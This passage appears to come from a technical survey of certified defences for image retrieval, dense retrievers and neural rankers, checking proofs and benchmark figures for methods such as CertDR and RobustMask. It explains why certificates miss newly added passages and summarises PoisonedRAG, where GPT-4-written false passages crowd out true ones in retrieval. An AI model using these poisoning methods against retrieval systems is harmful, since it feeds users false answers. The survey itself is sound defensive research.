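where $h$ is the base network and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. This average has a finite Lipschitz constant, which is the most the output can move per unit of change in the input.

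Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, proved this for embeddings of length 1. If the image moves in a direction $v$ of length 1, differentiating the average shows that the embedding changes at the rate

$$\frac1{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[(z\cdot v)\,h(x+z)\big].$$

Since $h$ always has length 1, this vector is no longer than $\mathbb E|z\cdot v|/\sigma^2$. Only the component of the noise along $v$ matters, and that component is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, whose average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most

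$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\approx\frac{0.80}{\sigma},$$

however many pixels the image has and however many dimensions the embedding has.

Wu, Zhang and Huang used a slightly sharper bound based on overlap. The noisy copies of the original and altered images follow two normal distributions with centres $\|\delta\|$ apart, where $\delta$ is the change to the image. If no base embedding is longer than $F$, the smoothed embedding moves by at most

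$$2F\Big(2\Phi\Big(\frac{\|\delta\|}{2\sigma}\Big)-1\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Requiring this to be less than $d/2$ gives the certified radius

$$r=2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac12+\frac{d}{8F}\Big).$$

For $F=1$, $d=0.4$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is about 0.13. The images in the experiments have 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.13 could alter one of these values by 0.13, or all of them by about a twelfth of a brightness step on the usual 0–255 scale.

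The overlap bound gives a certified radius less than 8% longer than the Lipschitz bound does, so the choice between them matters little. Wu, Zhang and Huang plot the overlap bound as much tighter for large changes, but the 8% figure covers the full possible range of $d$, which cannot exceed $2F$. This limit also means that the radius cannot exceed about $1.35\sigma$, however well the network separates the classes.

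### Sampling and results for images

Wu, Zhang and Huang estimate each smoothed embedding from random copies, so they subtract an allowance from the measured margin. At 99% confidence and with 128-dimensional embeddings of length 1, their formula gives the following values for a measured $d$ of 0.4 and $\sigma=0.5$:

| Noisy copies per image | Subtracted from $d$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
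| 1,000 | 0.68 | none |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.058 |
| 100,000 | 0.068 | 0.104 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 0.119 |

The proof behind this allowance has a small gap. It covers sampling errors only for the query, the nearest image from another class and the image from the right class that appears nearest. But which image of the right class appears nearest depends on the sampled embeddings, so the proof has to cover every image in that class. For the main test collection, which has about five images per product, this correction raises the allowance from 0.068 to 0.069. The paper also uses a collection of bird photographs with 59 images per class, for which the corrected allowance is about 0.076.

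The main experiments used Online-Products, a set of 120,053 product photographs, with 11,318 products for training and another 1,000 for testing. Wu, Zhang and Huang plot certified Recall@1 against the radius. With little noise, they could certify small radii for many queries but no large ones. Adding more noise let them certify larger radii but made retrieval worse. Training the base network on noisy images improved the results at every noise level. At $\sigma=1$, the allowance for sampling error ruled out about 14% of queries when they used 10,000 noisy copies of each image, and about 4% when they used 100,000. Processing 100,000 copies of one image took about three minutes on an older graphics card.

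*RetrievalGuard* smooths both the stored images and the query. *Optimizing Certified Radius of Zero-shot Composed Image Retrieval via Text Guidance* (2026) smooths only the query picture, so the system can encode the stored images once, as usual. Its queries combine a picture with words that describe a desired change, and the attacker may alter only the picture. The guarantee allows the smoothed picture embedding to move by half the margin in the picture distances plus an eighth of a margin that comes from the words. The supplement prints the inequality behind the factor of one eighth backwards, but the value it uses is conservative. With 10,000 noisy copies of the query picture, the system found the right image but could not certify it for about 38% of queries. With 75,000 copies, this fell to about 13%. With an embedding model of two billion parameters, even 1,000 copies took about a minute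 per query.

### Certifying a place in a ranked list

A Recall@1 certificate applies only to the first result. Kakizaki, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2025), in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval*, extend the guarantee to any place in the list. They define a candidate image as robust if no change of size at most $\epsilon$ can move it by more than $\alpha$ places. They consider two attackers, one who alters the query and one who alters the stored images, possibly all of them at once.

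The method finds a lower and an upper limit on each candidate's distance from the query after an attack. Suppose there are four candidates:

| Candidate | Smallest possible distance | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.80 |

B is certain to stay behind A and ahead of D, but C might overtake it, so B's rank is 2 or 3 after any allowed attack. In general, a candidate's best possible rank is one more than the number of candidates certain to be closer, and its worst is the total number of candidates minus the number certain to be farther away.

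Kakizaki and colleagues use limits on embedding distances to prove that a relevant image stays in the top K. Certified top-K robustness instead guarantees that lower-ranked documents stay out of the top K. The same limits can prove this too, because a lower-ranked candidate cannot enter the top K if at least K others are certain to be closer to the query.

Their certified version of Recall@K counts a query if at least one image of the right class is in the top K and provably stays there. The test requires that the image's rank change by at most $\alpha$ in either direction, where $\alpha$ is K minus the rank. This can undercount safe queries. For example, when K = 10, an image at rank 10 fails if it might rise to rank 9, although it would still be in the top ten.

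Their deterministic method computes limits on the distance between two embeddings without sampling. It starts with a range of possible values for every pixel of one image and calculates the resulting range at each layer of the network, ending with a range for each coordinate of the embedding. If a coordinate lies between $l$ and $h$ and the other image's embedding has the value $y$ there, the two values differ by at least $\max(0,\,l-y,\,y-h)$ and at most $\max(|l-y|,|h-y|)$. Combining these limits across all coordinates gives the limits on the distance.

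This takes only about three network evaluations per pair of images, but the ranges widen from layer to layer. Kakizaki and colleagues could not certify any case with ordinarily trained networks, so they penalized wide distance ranges during training. On three collections of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects, at most 32 × 32 pixels), the penalty gave much higher certified recall than training on attacked images, which produced almost no certificates. The penalty also lowered ordinary recall, though less for larger K. On 224 × 224 pixel photographs of birds, the trained network gave every image the same embedding, which no attack can change but which is useless for search.

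For larger images they smooth the distance. If $s$ is the average over noisy copies of half the distance between two unit-length embeddings, then $s$ lies between 0 and 1, and a change of length $\epsilon$ to the noisy image keeps it between

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(s)-\epsilon/\sigma\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(s)+\epsilon/\sigma\big).$$

A query change of size $\epsilon$ cannot reverse the order of two candidates with average half-distances $s_1<s_2$ if $\epsilon<\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(s_2)-\Phi^{-1}(s_1)\big)$. With distances of 0.8 and 1.2 and $\sigma=0.5$, this radius is 0.127, almost the same as the 0.126 that RetrievalGuard gives for a margin of 0.4. With distances of 0.2 and 0.6, the radius rises to 0.19, but RetrievalGuard's formula still gives 0.126 because it uses only the difference between the distances. The comparison is approximate because averaging distances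 is not quite the same as measuring the distance between averages.

Kakizaki and colleagues tested this method on images of birds, cars and products, with 100 queries and 1,000 candidates for each collection. Training on noisy images again raised both ordinary and certified recall, and stronger noise again raised one while lowering the other. The amount of computation depends heavily on which images the attacker can change. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, certifying against a change to the query takes 101,000 network evaluations. Certifying against changes to the stored images takes about 100 million, because every candidate needs its own noisy copies.

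### What changes when the documents are texts

In text search the attacker usually edits a stored document, so the case that takes more computation is the usual one. Words are also discrete, so a defender cannot add Gaussian noise to them directly. The defender could add noise to the network's word vectors instead, but the resulting radius would cover a word swap only if the two words' vectors were close enough together. A radius around the finished embedding, such as 0.13, does not by itself correspond to a definite set of edits, because adding "not" to a passage might barely move its embedding while replacing a product name might move it a long way.

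There seem to be no published certificates for text embedding retrievers except RAGPart's voting condition, which depends on an unproven assumption about dilution. Other recent work measures robustness by experiment. For example, *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) defines robustness as ranking performance on unseen test data, including data that attackers have altered.

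However, the masking argument for rankers does give a limit on the embedding. The following bound is a derivation from it, not a published result. Let $h(d_V)$ be the unit-length embedding of a copy of document $d$ in which only the words at positions $V$ are visible, and let $g(d)$ be the average of these embeddings over all random copies. Only copies that show a changed word get a new embedding, and it lies at a distance of at most 2 from the old one because both have length 1. Therefore

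$$\|g(d')-g(d)\|\le 2D,$$

where $D$ is the probability that a copy shows at least one changed word. If the same $D$ applies to all lower documents, the top K are safe whenever the margin exceeds $2D$.

With six of 58 words visible, one changed word gives $2D\approx0.21$, so a margin of 0.17 is too small. The ranker bound needed only $D$ because its scores lay between 0 and 1, while dot products cover a range twice as wide. The deletion bound also doubles, to $2(1-p^r)$ for any $r$ edits, including insertions, if each word is deleted with probability $p$.

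The smoothed retriever has one advantage over a smoothed ranker. The dot product of the query with an average embedding equals the average of the dot products:

$$u\cdot g(d)=\mathbb E_V\big[u\cdot h(d_V)\big].$$

A system can therefore compute $g(d)$ once, store it and use it for every query, whereas a ranker has to process all the copies again for each query. But the system must not rescale $g(d)$ to length 1. Because $g(d)$ is an average of unit vectors, it is usually shorter than 1. If its length is 0.5, rescaling doubles it, along with any movement that does not change its length.

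### Can the index avoid random sampling?

Sampling errors could affect any of the 8.84 million passages in MS MARCO, so the allowance must cover them all. Under Kakizaki and colleagues' method of covering every candidate, the allowance for comparing two documents at 95% confidence is about 0.40 with 1,000 copies per passage and 0.04 with 100,000. An encoder that processes 5,000 passages per second would take about half an hour to index the collection normally, 20 days with 1,000 copies of each passage, and more than five years with 100,000.

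A defender can avoid this by fixing the masks in advance. The defender divides the 58 positions of a passage into ten groups, for instance by putting positions 1, 11, 21 and so on into one group, and makes ten copies that each show one group. Every word is visible in exactly one copy, so $R$ changed words affect at most $R$ of the ten embeddings. The average moves by at most $2R/10$, which is close to the random-masking bound for small $R$. This method has no sampling error, and indexing takes about five hours at the same speed.

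Storing the ten embeddings separately gives a better bound. No copy can score above 1, so the worst possible result of $R$ changes is that the $R$ lowest-scoring copies all rise to 1. The table applies this to the advertisement, with an average score of 0.61 and the forum answer at 0.78:

| Changed words | Highest score from the average alone | All ten copies score 0.61 | Five copies score 0.41 and five 0.81 |
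|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

A guarantee requires the separate scores, not just their average. It covers four changed words if the scores are all equal and two if they are split. Storing ten embeddings per passage, at 768 dimensions and four bytes per number, would take about 270 gigabytes for the whole collection instead of 27. The defender also has to check many more documents for each query, because a document with a lower average may have a higher upper bound on its score.

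Like random masking, this construction only covers word replacements. It also requires an encoder that can produce a useful embedding of a passage from six scattered words, and RAGPart lost relevant documents even with much longer fragments.

### How large are the margins in a big collection?

Measured margins for smoothed text retrievers do not seem to be available, so they can only be estimated roughly. If the scores of 8.84 million passages for one query follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical gap between ranks 10 and 11 is about 0.002. In a collection of only 1,000 passages, that gap would still be only about 0.004. Rank has a larger effect than collection size, since the gap between ranks 1 and 2 in the large collection is about 0.02.

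Real scores may not follow this distribution. A passage that answers the question directly may score well above the rest, which would make a top-1 certificate easier to obtain. But web collections contain near-duplicates, and if the documents at ranks K and K+1 have almost the same text, the margin between them is close to zero.

A margin of 0.002 is too small for any of these bounds to certify on a 58-word passage. Even if each copy showed only one word, a single change could move the average embedding by 2/58, or about 0.034. Scoring the copies separately does not solve the problem either, because with ten groups and a lower-ranked document scoring 0.778, one changed word could add at least 0.022 to that document's score.

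A weaker but more realistic guarantee would protect the top ten only from documents below rank 100. Under the same normal distribution, the gap between ranks 10 and 101 is about 0.05. If the tenth document scores 0.78, the document at rank 101 scores about 0.73, and one changed word can raise that by about 0.027 when all ten copies score equally. The certificate would then cover one changed word but not two, and it would not rule out documents at ranks 11 to 100 entering the top ten.

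## How much do the certificates guarantee on real benchmarks, and how loose are they?

Only two certified rankers, CertDR and RobustMask, seem to have published benchmark results. CertDR certifies about one query in seven at K = 1 and almost none at large K. RobustMask's main figure is several times higher, but it concerns a different kind of attack and relies on a formula that may not be valid.

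### How many queries does CertDR certify?

Wu and colleagues tested CertDR on 200 queries from each of the two MS MARCO collections, with 100 candidates per query and 1,000 random copies for each smoothed score. BM25 supplied the candidate passages, and another word-matching method supplied the candidate documents. With the attacker free to swap every word for a listed synonym, they certified three rankers: BM25 itself, an older neural ranker called Duet, and BERT. The table gives the CRQ of each in per cent:

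| K | BERT, passages | BERT, documents | Duet, passages | Duet, documents | BM25, passages | BM25, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
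| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

These percentages represent few queries. BERT's 9.5% at K = 10 on passages is 19 queries, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 14%. Its 3.0% on documents is six queries, with an interval of about 1% to 6%. BM25's CRQ on documents is 0.5% from K = 30 to K = 90, which is a single query at each K. Wu and colleagues attribute this result to BM25's use of word statistics, but one query is too little evidence to support an explanation.

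On passages, BERT's CRQ doubles from 7.5% at K = 4 to 15.0% at K = 5. CRQ can rise with K because each K tests a different gap. If the documents at ranks 4 and 5 have nearly equal scores and the one at rank 6 is far behind, the top five are safe but the top four are not. Wu and colleagues found this pattern behind the jump.

They also note that certified rates are lower for rankers than for text classifiers, and suggest this is because ranking is more complex. A simpler reason may be that rankers have smaller margins. A confident classifier gives nearly all its votes to one class, but a confident ranker may score the documents at ranks 10 and 11 both at 0.99, which leaves almost no margin between them.

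Certification also lowers ranking quality. BERT's MRR@10 on documents falls from 0.44 to 0.36, a loss of 18%, even with training on random copies. Liu and colleagues later applied CertDR to their own BERT ranker on passages and found a smaller loss of 7%, from 34.3 to 31.9 out of 100.

### Why do attacks still succeed on certified queries?

Wu and colleagues also attacked the rankers with the synonym-swap attack PRADA. Without a defence, 96.7% of the attacked documents and 91.4% of the attacked passages rose in the ranking. Training BERT on texts with random synonym swaps, a common empirical defence, lowered these rates to 57.0% and 64.6%. For CertDR, they counted only attacks on queries with a certificate, and 40.0% of the documents and 57.4% of the passages still rose.

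These successes are consistent with the certificates, because the measure counts any improvement in rank, while the certificates guarantee only that nothing enters the top ten for documents (K = 10) or the top five for passages (K = 5).

The comparison with the empirical defence is also uneven, because its 57.0% and 64.6% cover all queries, while CertDR's figures cover only those that passed its test. Going by the CRQ table, that is six queries for documents and 30 for passages. These queries are probably easier to defend, since a query passes only if its margin is large and the documents below rank K have few words that an attacker can usefully swap. A fair comparison would use the empirical defence's success rate on the same six and 30 queries.

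*Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023) trains rankers to give attacked and original documents similar scores. It uses CertDR as a baseline and has the same problem, because it scores CertDR by the conditional measure and the other defences by the ordinary one. But it finds that CertDR's ranking quality is about the same on clean and attacked data, which is a more direct sign that the smoothing works.

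Wu and colleagues could also have used their data to test the certificates. No attack on a certified query should have put a document into the top K, apart from the errors that 95% confidence allows. They don't report how many such attacks succeeded.

### What does RobustMask's 58% measure?

In their introduction, Liu and colleagues write that RobustMask reaches a CRQ of 58% at K = 10, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. The 9.5% figure is Wu and colleagues' result for BERT on passages. The two methods defend against different attacks, and each would certify nothing under the other's limit. If an attacker may change every word, no masked copy can hide the whole edit, so RobustMask's bound rises to 1, which no margin can exceed. CertDR's bound also rises to 1 if an attacker may use a single word from outside the synonym table, because the old and new perturbation sets may then have nothing in common.

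The base rankers and their training also differed. The paper doesn't give the masking rate behind the 58% or the number of changed words it covers. RobustMask's theorem is unsound as printed, so the figure would be in doubt even with these details.

The CRQ's trend with the masking rate is another reason for doubt. Liu and colleagues plot the CRQ for K = 1, 3, 5 and 10 and report that it falls as they hide more words. This is hard to explain under the sound bound, which requires a margin of 0.71 for even one changed word in a 58-word passage when 30% of the words are hidden, but 0.10 when 90% are. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gaps in a list cannot add up to more than 1, and a query can have a gap above 0.71 at only one rank. Light masking should therefore certify very few queries at any given K, and heavier masking should raise the CRQ until too few words remain for the ranker to score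 relevance accurately.

One possible explanation is that the CRQ includes queries with a certified radius of zero. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to the model abstaining more often when it compares two documents, because the difference in relevance is not statistically significant. That would make sense if the CRQ counted every query for which the order of ranks K and K+1 is statistically clear. The 58% would then be the share of queries for which that order is clear without any attack. The other possibility is that the program used one of the formulas that understate the attacker's power.

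The printed algorithm for the certified radius has a related fault. It increases the number of changed words until the test fails, then returns that number instead of the last one that passed. Read literally, it would give a radius of one word to a query with no protection. The actual program may handle this correctly.

According to the abstract, RobustMask also certifies over 20% of candidate documents within the top ten against changes to up to 30% of their content. This is a percentage of candidate documents, not queries, so it cannot be compared with the 58% or with any CRQ. Thirty per cent of an average passage is about 17 words. RanMASK's certificates for more than half of the news items covered five changed words, and for sentiment Zeng and colleagues report only two. Certifying 17 changed words on a harder kind of decision would be a large advance and would need a sound proof.

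### How much ranking quality does masking cost?

RobustMask appears to cost very little. Liu and colleagues compared it with the BERT ranker they had trained on pairs of documents, here called the pairwise BERT ranker. All scores are out of 100:

| Ranker | MS MARCO, MRR@10 | MS MARCO, NDCG@10 | TREC DL 2019, MRR@10 | TREC DL 2019, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise BERT ranker | 34.3 | 40.4 | 85.7 | 71.2 |
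| With CertDR | 31.9 | 36.9 | 77.4 | 66.1 |
| With CertDR, no training on random copies | 19.5 | 23.5 | 66.7 | 54.2 |
| Trained with 30% of words masked | 34.0 | 40.2 | 84.5 | 71.7 |
| Trained with 60% of words masked | 34.1 | 40.3 | 83.6 | 71.5 |

The last two rows may not describe the smoothed ranker. Liu and colleagues attribute the small losses to a mismatch between training and testing, because ordinary test documents contain no mask symbols. But a smoothed ranker always reads masked copies, so this explanation makes sense only if the scores come from a ranker that read whole, unmasked documents, and that ranker has no certificate.

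A separate test of the averaged ranker used only TREC DL 2019, because scoring many copies for thousands of MS MARCO queries took too long. Quality dropped slightly in most cases, and the number of copies averaged (50, 100 or 200) made little difference. The table has no row for 90% masking, the setting that gave the best protection against attacks.

### How well does RobustMask withstand real attacks?

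Liu and colleagues ran four attacks on TREC DL 2019, each changing at most 5% of a document. Besides keyword stuffing and PRADA, they used semantic collision, which adds text that the model wrongly scores as relevant, and the Pairwise Anchor Trigger attack (PAT), which adds a short phrase optimised to move the document above a higher-ranked one. PRADA is the most relevant of the four because the certificates don't cover inserted text.

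The percentages below are attack success rates, although the paper's captions call them defence success rates. BGE is a widely used embedding model, and the two rows for adversarial training show empirical defences that train BERT on attacked inputs:

| Ranker | Keyword stuffing, top 10 | Collision, top 10 | PAT, top 10 | PRADA, top 10 | PRADA, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, undefended | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
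| Adversarial training on word vectors | 73.8% | 75.6% | 31.7% | 38.1% | 64.3% |
| Adversarial training on PAT examples | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% | 50.0% |
| RobustMask on BERT, 30% masked | 64.3% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 38.1% | 28.6% |
| RobustMask on BERT, 60% masked | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% | 23.8% |
| RobustMask on BERT, 90% masked | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% | 21.4% |
| BGE, undefended | 97.6% | 68.3% | 31.7% | 35.7% | 30.9% |
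| RobustMask on BGE, 30% masked | 83.3% | 36.9% | 4.87% | 21.9% | 7.3% |
| RobustMask on BGE, 60% masked | 14.3% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| RobustMask on BGE, 90% masked | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of these percentages equal a whole number divided by 41 or 42, so each probably comes from about one attack per graded query, and one attack changes the result by 2.4 points. Against PRADA in the top ten, RobustMask beat adversarial training on PAT examples only when it masked 90% of the words, and then by only three attacks. In the top 20, RobustMask was clearly better at every masking rate.

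The zeros for BGE with 90% masking are hard to interpret without a measure of ranking quality at that setting, because a retriever that can no longer distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones might also be difficult to manipulate.

The introduction also states that RobustMask lowers PRADA's success rate from 57.4% to 16.7%. The 57.4% is CertDR's rate on certified MS MARCO passage queries, where any rise in rank counts as a success. The 16.7% doesn't appear in the attack results. It equals 7 out of 42, so it may come from the same TREC DL 2019 experiment at a setting that the paper leaves out. The two figures therefore probably differ in both their queries and their definition of success. Their difference doesn't measure an improvement over CertDR, which the attack experiments don't include.

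### Where do the certificates lose ground?

CertDR fails to certify most queries, but many of those may be safe. A safe query can fail the test for several reasons, some of which are much easier to remove than others.

CertDR's bound ignores how the ranker works and assumes that every new random copy could receive a score of 1. This can make it loose for a ranker such as BM25, whose score depends on the document's length and on how often the query's words appear in it. A word swap leaves the length unchanged, so an attacker can gain only by turning a word into one of the query's words. If the query contains "keep", changing "store" to "keep" raises the advertisement's score, but swapping "fresh" for another adjective does not. The bound still counts both words.

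For ordinary BM25, one could calculate the highest possible score directly from the synonym table and count exactly how many lists are safe. Smoothing complicates this slightly because random copies may contain query words that the document lacks. Wu and colleagues did not do this calculation, so the CRQ of 2.5% for BM25 on passages at K = 10 may mainly reflect a loose bound and is poor evidence of how robust BM25 is.

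The simplified test also loses certificates because it uses the largest $o_d$ (the share of copies that an edit can replace) among the documents ranked below K. At K = 1, this is the largest value among 99 candidates. Checking each document separately would avoid this loss with almost no extra computation.

The allowance for sampling reduces every margin by another 0.086. The gaps between neighbouring scores add up to at most 1, so at most eleven of them can exceed 0.086. With 100 candidates there are 99 possible values of K, so CertDR's average CRQ over all of them cannot exceed 11%, however robust the ranker is. Reducing the allowance to 0.01 would require about 74,000 copies per document.

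Even with perfect sampling, many margins would be small, partly because of a limitation in the guarantee itself rather than in the proof. If the documents at ranks 10 and 11 are almost equally relevant, an attacker may be able to swap them with one word, and a correct test should not produce a certificate in that case.

### What do the results for long documents imply?

Long documents should be much harder to certify than passages, because $o_d$ grows with every word that has an overlap below 1 (the overlap is the share of random replacements that a word has in common with its worst synonym). If all words had the same overlap, the values would be:

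| Overlap of every word | $o_d$, 58 words | $o_d$, 400 words | $o_d$, 1,129 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.99999 |
| 0.999 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Yet at K = 1, BERT's CRQ was slightly higher on documents (15.5%) than on passages (14.0%). To pass the test, all 99 lower documents must have an $o_d$ below 0.914, even in the extreme case where the first document scores 1 and the second scores 0, a margin of 1. For a document of 1,129 words, the geometric mean of the overlaps would have to exceed 0.9978. If the swappable words each had an overlap of 0.9, the document could contain at most 23. With a more ordinary margin of 0.5, it could contain only five.

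One possible explanation is that most words have an overlap of exactly 1, which could happen if Wu and colleagues built their perturbation sets the way Ye and colleagues did. Long texts could then have a small $o_d$ even though the attacker can change many words.

BERT may also have processed only the beginning of each document. The standard model accepts 512 tokens, roughly 400 English words, and the proof doesn't need to cover words beyond that limit. If so, the geometric mean of the overlaps would have to exceed 0.994 in the extreme case and 0.9987 with a margin of 0.5. BM25 has no length limit, and its CRQ at K = 1 was far lower on documents (3.0%) than on passages (12.5%). This fits the truncation explanation, although the three rankers' scores may also be spread differently.

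A third possibility is that the experiments let the attacker change only some of the words, since Wu and colleagues say they "mainly" consider changes to all of them. They don't report the overlaps or a truncation length, but they have published their code, so it should be possible to check. Until someone does, the results for documents are hard to apply to another synonym table or a ranker that reads longer texts.

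### How could one measure the looseness?

The certified share of queries is a lower limit on the share that is safe. A strong attack gives an upper limit, because every query it breaks is unsafe. If a method certifies 19 of 200 queries and the best attack breaks 120, then between 19 and 80 queries are safe, and at most 61 safe queries are left uncertified. A better proof or a better attack can narrow this range.

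Both numbers must come from the same smoothed ranker, queries, K and limit on edits. The attacker must also try every document below rank K, and a query counts as broken if any edited document enters the top K. Attacking only one document per query would make the ranker look safer than it is.

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report both numbers on these terms, and no other published work on ranking seems to. Wu and colleagues give the certified share but count any rise in rank as a successful attack. Liu and colleagues measured both certified rates and attack success on TREC DL 2019, but the CRQ they plot isn't tied to the 5% limit used in the attacks. If an attack counts as successful only when a document enters the top ten, PRADA's 23.8% success rate at 90% masking means that at most about 76% of those queries are safe, but the matching lower limit is missing.

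In classification, accuracy on clean text is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a text that the classifier gets wrong without an attack cannot count as robustly correct. For Ye and colleagues' small network, clean and certified accuracy on film reviews differed by 6.9 percentage points, so the certificate missed at most that share of the reviews. With perturbation sets of 20 words instead of 100, the certificate could have missed up to 22.9% of them. Rankings have no such limit, because every list keeps its own top K when there is no attack. BERT's certified rate was 9.5% at K = 10, so the true rate could in principle be anything from about 9.5% to 100%.

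An exhaustive search could give nearly the exact answer for attacks that change only one word. If each of 58 words has ten synonyms, there are 580 possible edits to a passage. Scoring 1,000 random copies of each edited version takes 580,000 evaluations per passage, or about 52 million for the 90 passages below rank 10. That is a lot of computation, but it is possible for a small sample of queries and would show how much of the loss comes from the bound.

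Papers could also publish the margins. With the distribution of margins at each K and the lengths of the lower documents, readers could calculate the certified rate of a masking defence for any number of changed words. They could also apply a corrected formula without rerunning the ranker, and so see how many of RobustMask's certificates hold under the sound bound.

### How much computation do the certificates need?

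An ordinary reranker scores 100 candidates with 100 evaluations, while CertDR scores 1,000 copies of each candidate, which takes 100,000 evaluations per query. At an assumed speed of 2,000 query-passage pairs per second, reranking would take 50 seconds instead of 0.05. The 200 test queries require 20 million evaluations for each ranker and collection. All 6,980 MS MARCO development queries would require about 700 million, which may be why the test samples are so small.

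RobustMask needs less computation if it only has to rank. With 50 to 200 copies of each document, 100 candidates need 5,000 to 20,000 evaluations, or 2.5 to 10 seconds at the same speed. Liu and colleagues describe the overhead as low and note that graphics cards can process the copies in parallel, but they give no running times. Their MS MARCO lists contain 1,000 candidates per query, which takes ten times as many evaluations.

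A small number of copies is enough for a stable ranking, but a useful certificate needs many more, as Liu and colleagues also assume in their algorithm. Sampling error would reduce the margin by 0.38 with 50 copies and by 0.19 with 200, according to the formula behind CertDR's allowance of 0.086.

RobustMask uses further computation to estimate $\beta$, the extra factor in its theorem. One check of that estimate used 500 sets of attacked positions and 1,000 masks for each, or up to 500,000 masked copies. The sound bound doesn't use $\beta$, so a corrected version could skip this step.

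A search engine could compute certificates offline for common queries and recompute them when the candidates change, rather than certify every query as it arrives. But the certificates hold only for the smoothed ranker, so the engine would still have to average over many copies whenever it ranks results for a new query, even one it never certifies.

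## Does a certificate for small edits say anything about a newly added passage?

An edit certificate limits how much small edits can raise a low-ranked document's score. It generally gives no useful limit on a new passage's score, because the passage doesn't start from a low-ranked document. The exception is a new passage that closely copies one. A stronger certificate that kept every new passage out of the top results would also keep out good ones. However, each new passage can push an existing document down by at most one place.

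### The missing starting point

The edit certificates for rankers all bound an attacked text $d'$ in the same way:

$$\bar f(q,d')\le \bar f(q,d)+\text{an allowance for the edits that turn } d \text{ into } d'.$$

Here $d$ is a document already ranked below K, as the definition by Wu and colleagues requires. The proof works because $\bar f(q,d)$ is known and low, and the allowance is small when the edit is small.

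Suppose someone publishes a new 58-word page, unlike any existing one, claiming that boiled eggs keep for six weeks. The defender could pick an existing document as the starting point, such as the history of egg farming, which scores 0.35. But nearly all the words differ, so the allowance is close to 1 and the bound rules out nothing. The deletion bound for inserted text and RAGPart's fragment voting have the same limitation, because both need part of an original document to survive the attack.

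An attacker who already owns a low-ranked page can escape the certificate by replacing the page's whole text, just as easily as one who adds a new page. The certificate's coverage depends on how close the attacker's text is to a low-ranked document, not on whether the page is new.

### Which new passages does the certificate cover?

A pointwise ranker scores a passage by its words, regardless of who published it. If a new passage is within the edit limit of a document ranked below K, the certificate bounds the new passage's score whether it replaces that document or is added alongside it.

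With six of 58 words visible in each masked copy, changing one word moves a smoothed score by at most about 0.10, too little for the egg storage box advertisement to overtake the forum answer. Even if the seller published a hundred new pages, each a copy of the advertisement with one word changed, none would enter the top three. For a reranker, the certificate bounds the scores only of near-copies of documents in the candidate list.

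The masking bound limits how much a small edit can lower a score as well as raise it. It therefore keeps altered advertisements out of the top results, but it can also guarantee a place there for a near-copy of a *high-ranked* document. Suppose an attacker copies the food-safety advice, which scores 0.91, and changes "week" to "month". The false copy scores at least 0.81, so it is certain to enter the top three and push out the forum answer.

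### Could a stronger certificate keep out every new passage?

Let $X$ be the set of passages that people may add to the collection. A certificate against all of them would have to prove that

$$f(q,x)<f(q,d_K)\quad\text{for every } x\in X.$$

Suppose a food-safety agency publishes a better page about boiled eggs, and the ranker would score it at 0.88. If that page belongs to $X$, the condition fails, because 0.88 is more than 0.78. A ranker can meet the condition only if it would never move a new passage into the top K, however good the passage was. For a question about yesterday's election, such a ranker would have to keep showing pages from before the vote.

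This limit holds for any proof technique, including smoothing, because an attacker can submit exactly the words the agency would have written, and a ranker that sees only text must treat both submissions alike. The defender can avoid this limit only by narrowing $X$ or by using information other than the text, such as its source.

A certificate that excludes only harmful passages may be hard to obtain, because a ranker is trained to score relevance and usually cannot check facts. A page that gives six weeks as the storage time answers the question as directly as one that gives a week, so it may deserve its rank on relevance alone.

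The experiments of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, show how far relevance alone can carry a false passage. For each of 100 questions per dataset, they chose a wrong answer and had the language model GPT-4 write five short passages supporting it. They added these to collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, from which the system retrieved five per question. The table gives the average share of those five places that the false passages took:

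| Dataset | False passages as written | With added text to match the question, retriever unknown | With added text to match the question, retriever known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 96% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 36% | 89% | 94% |

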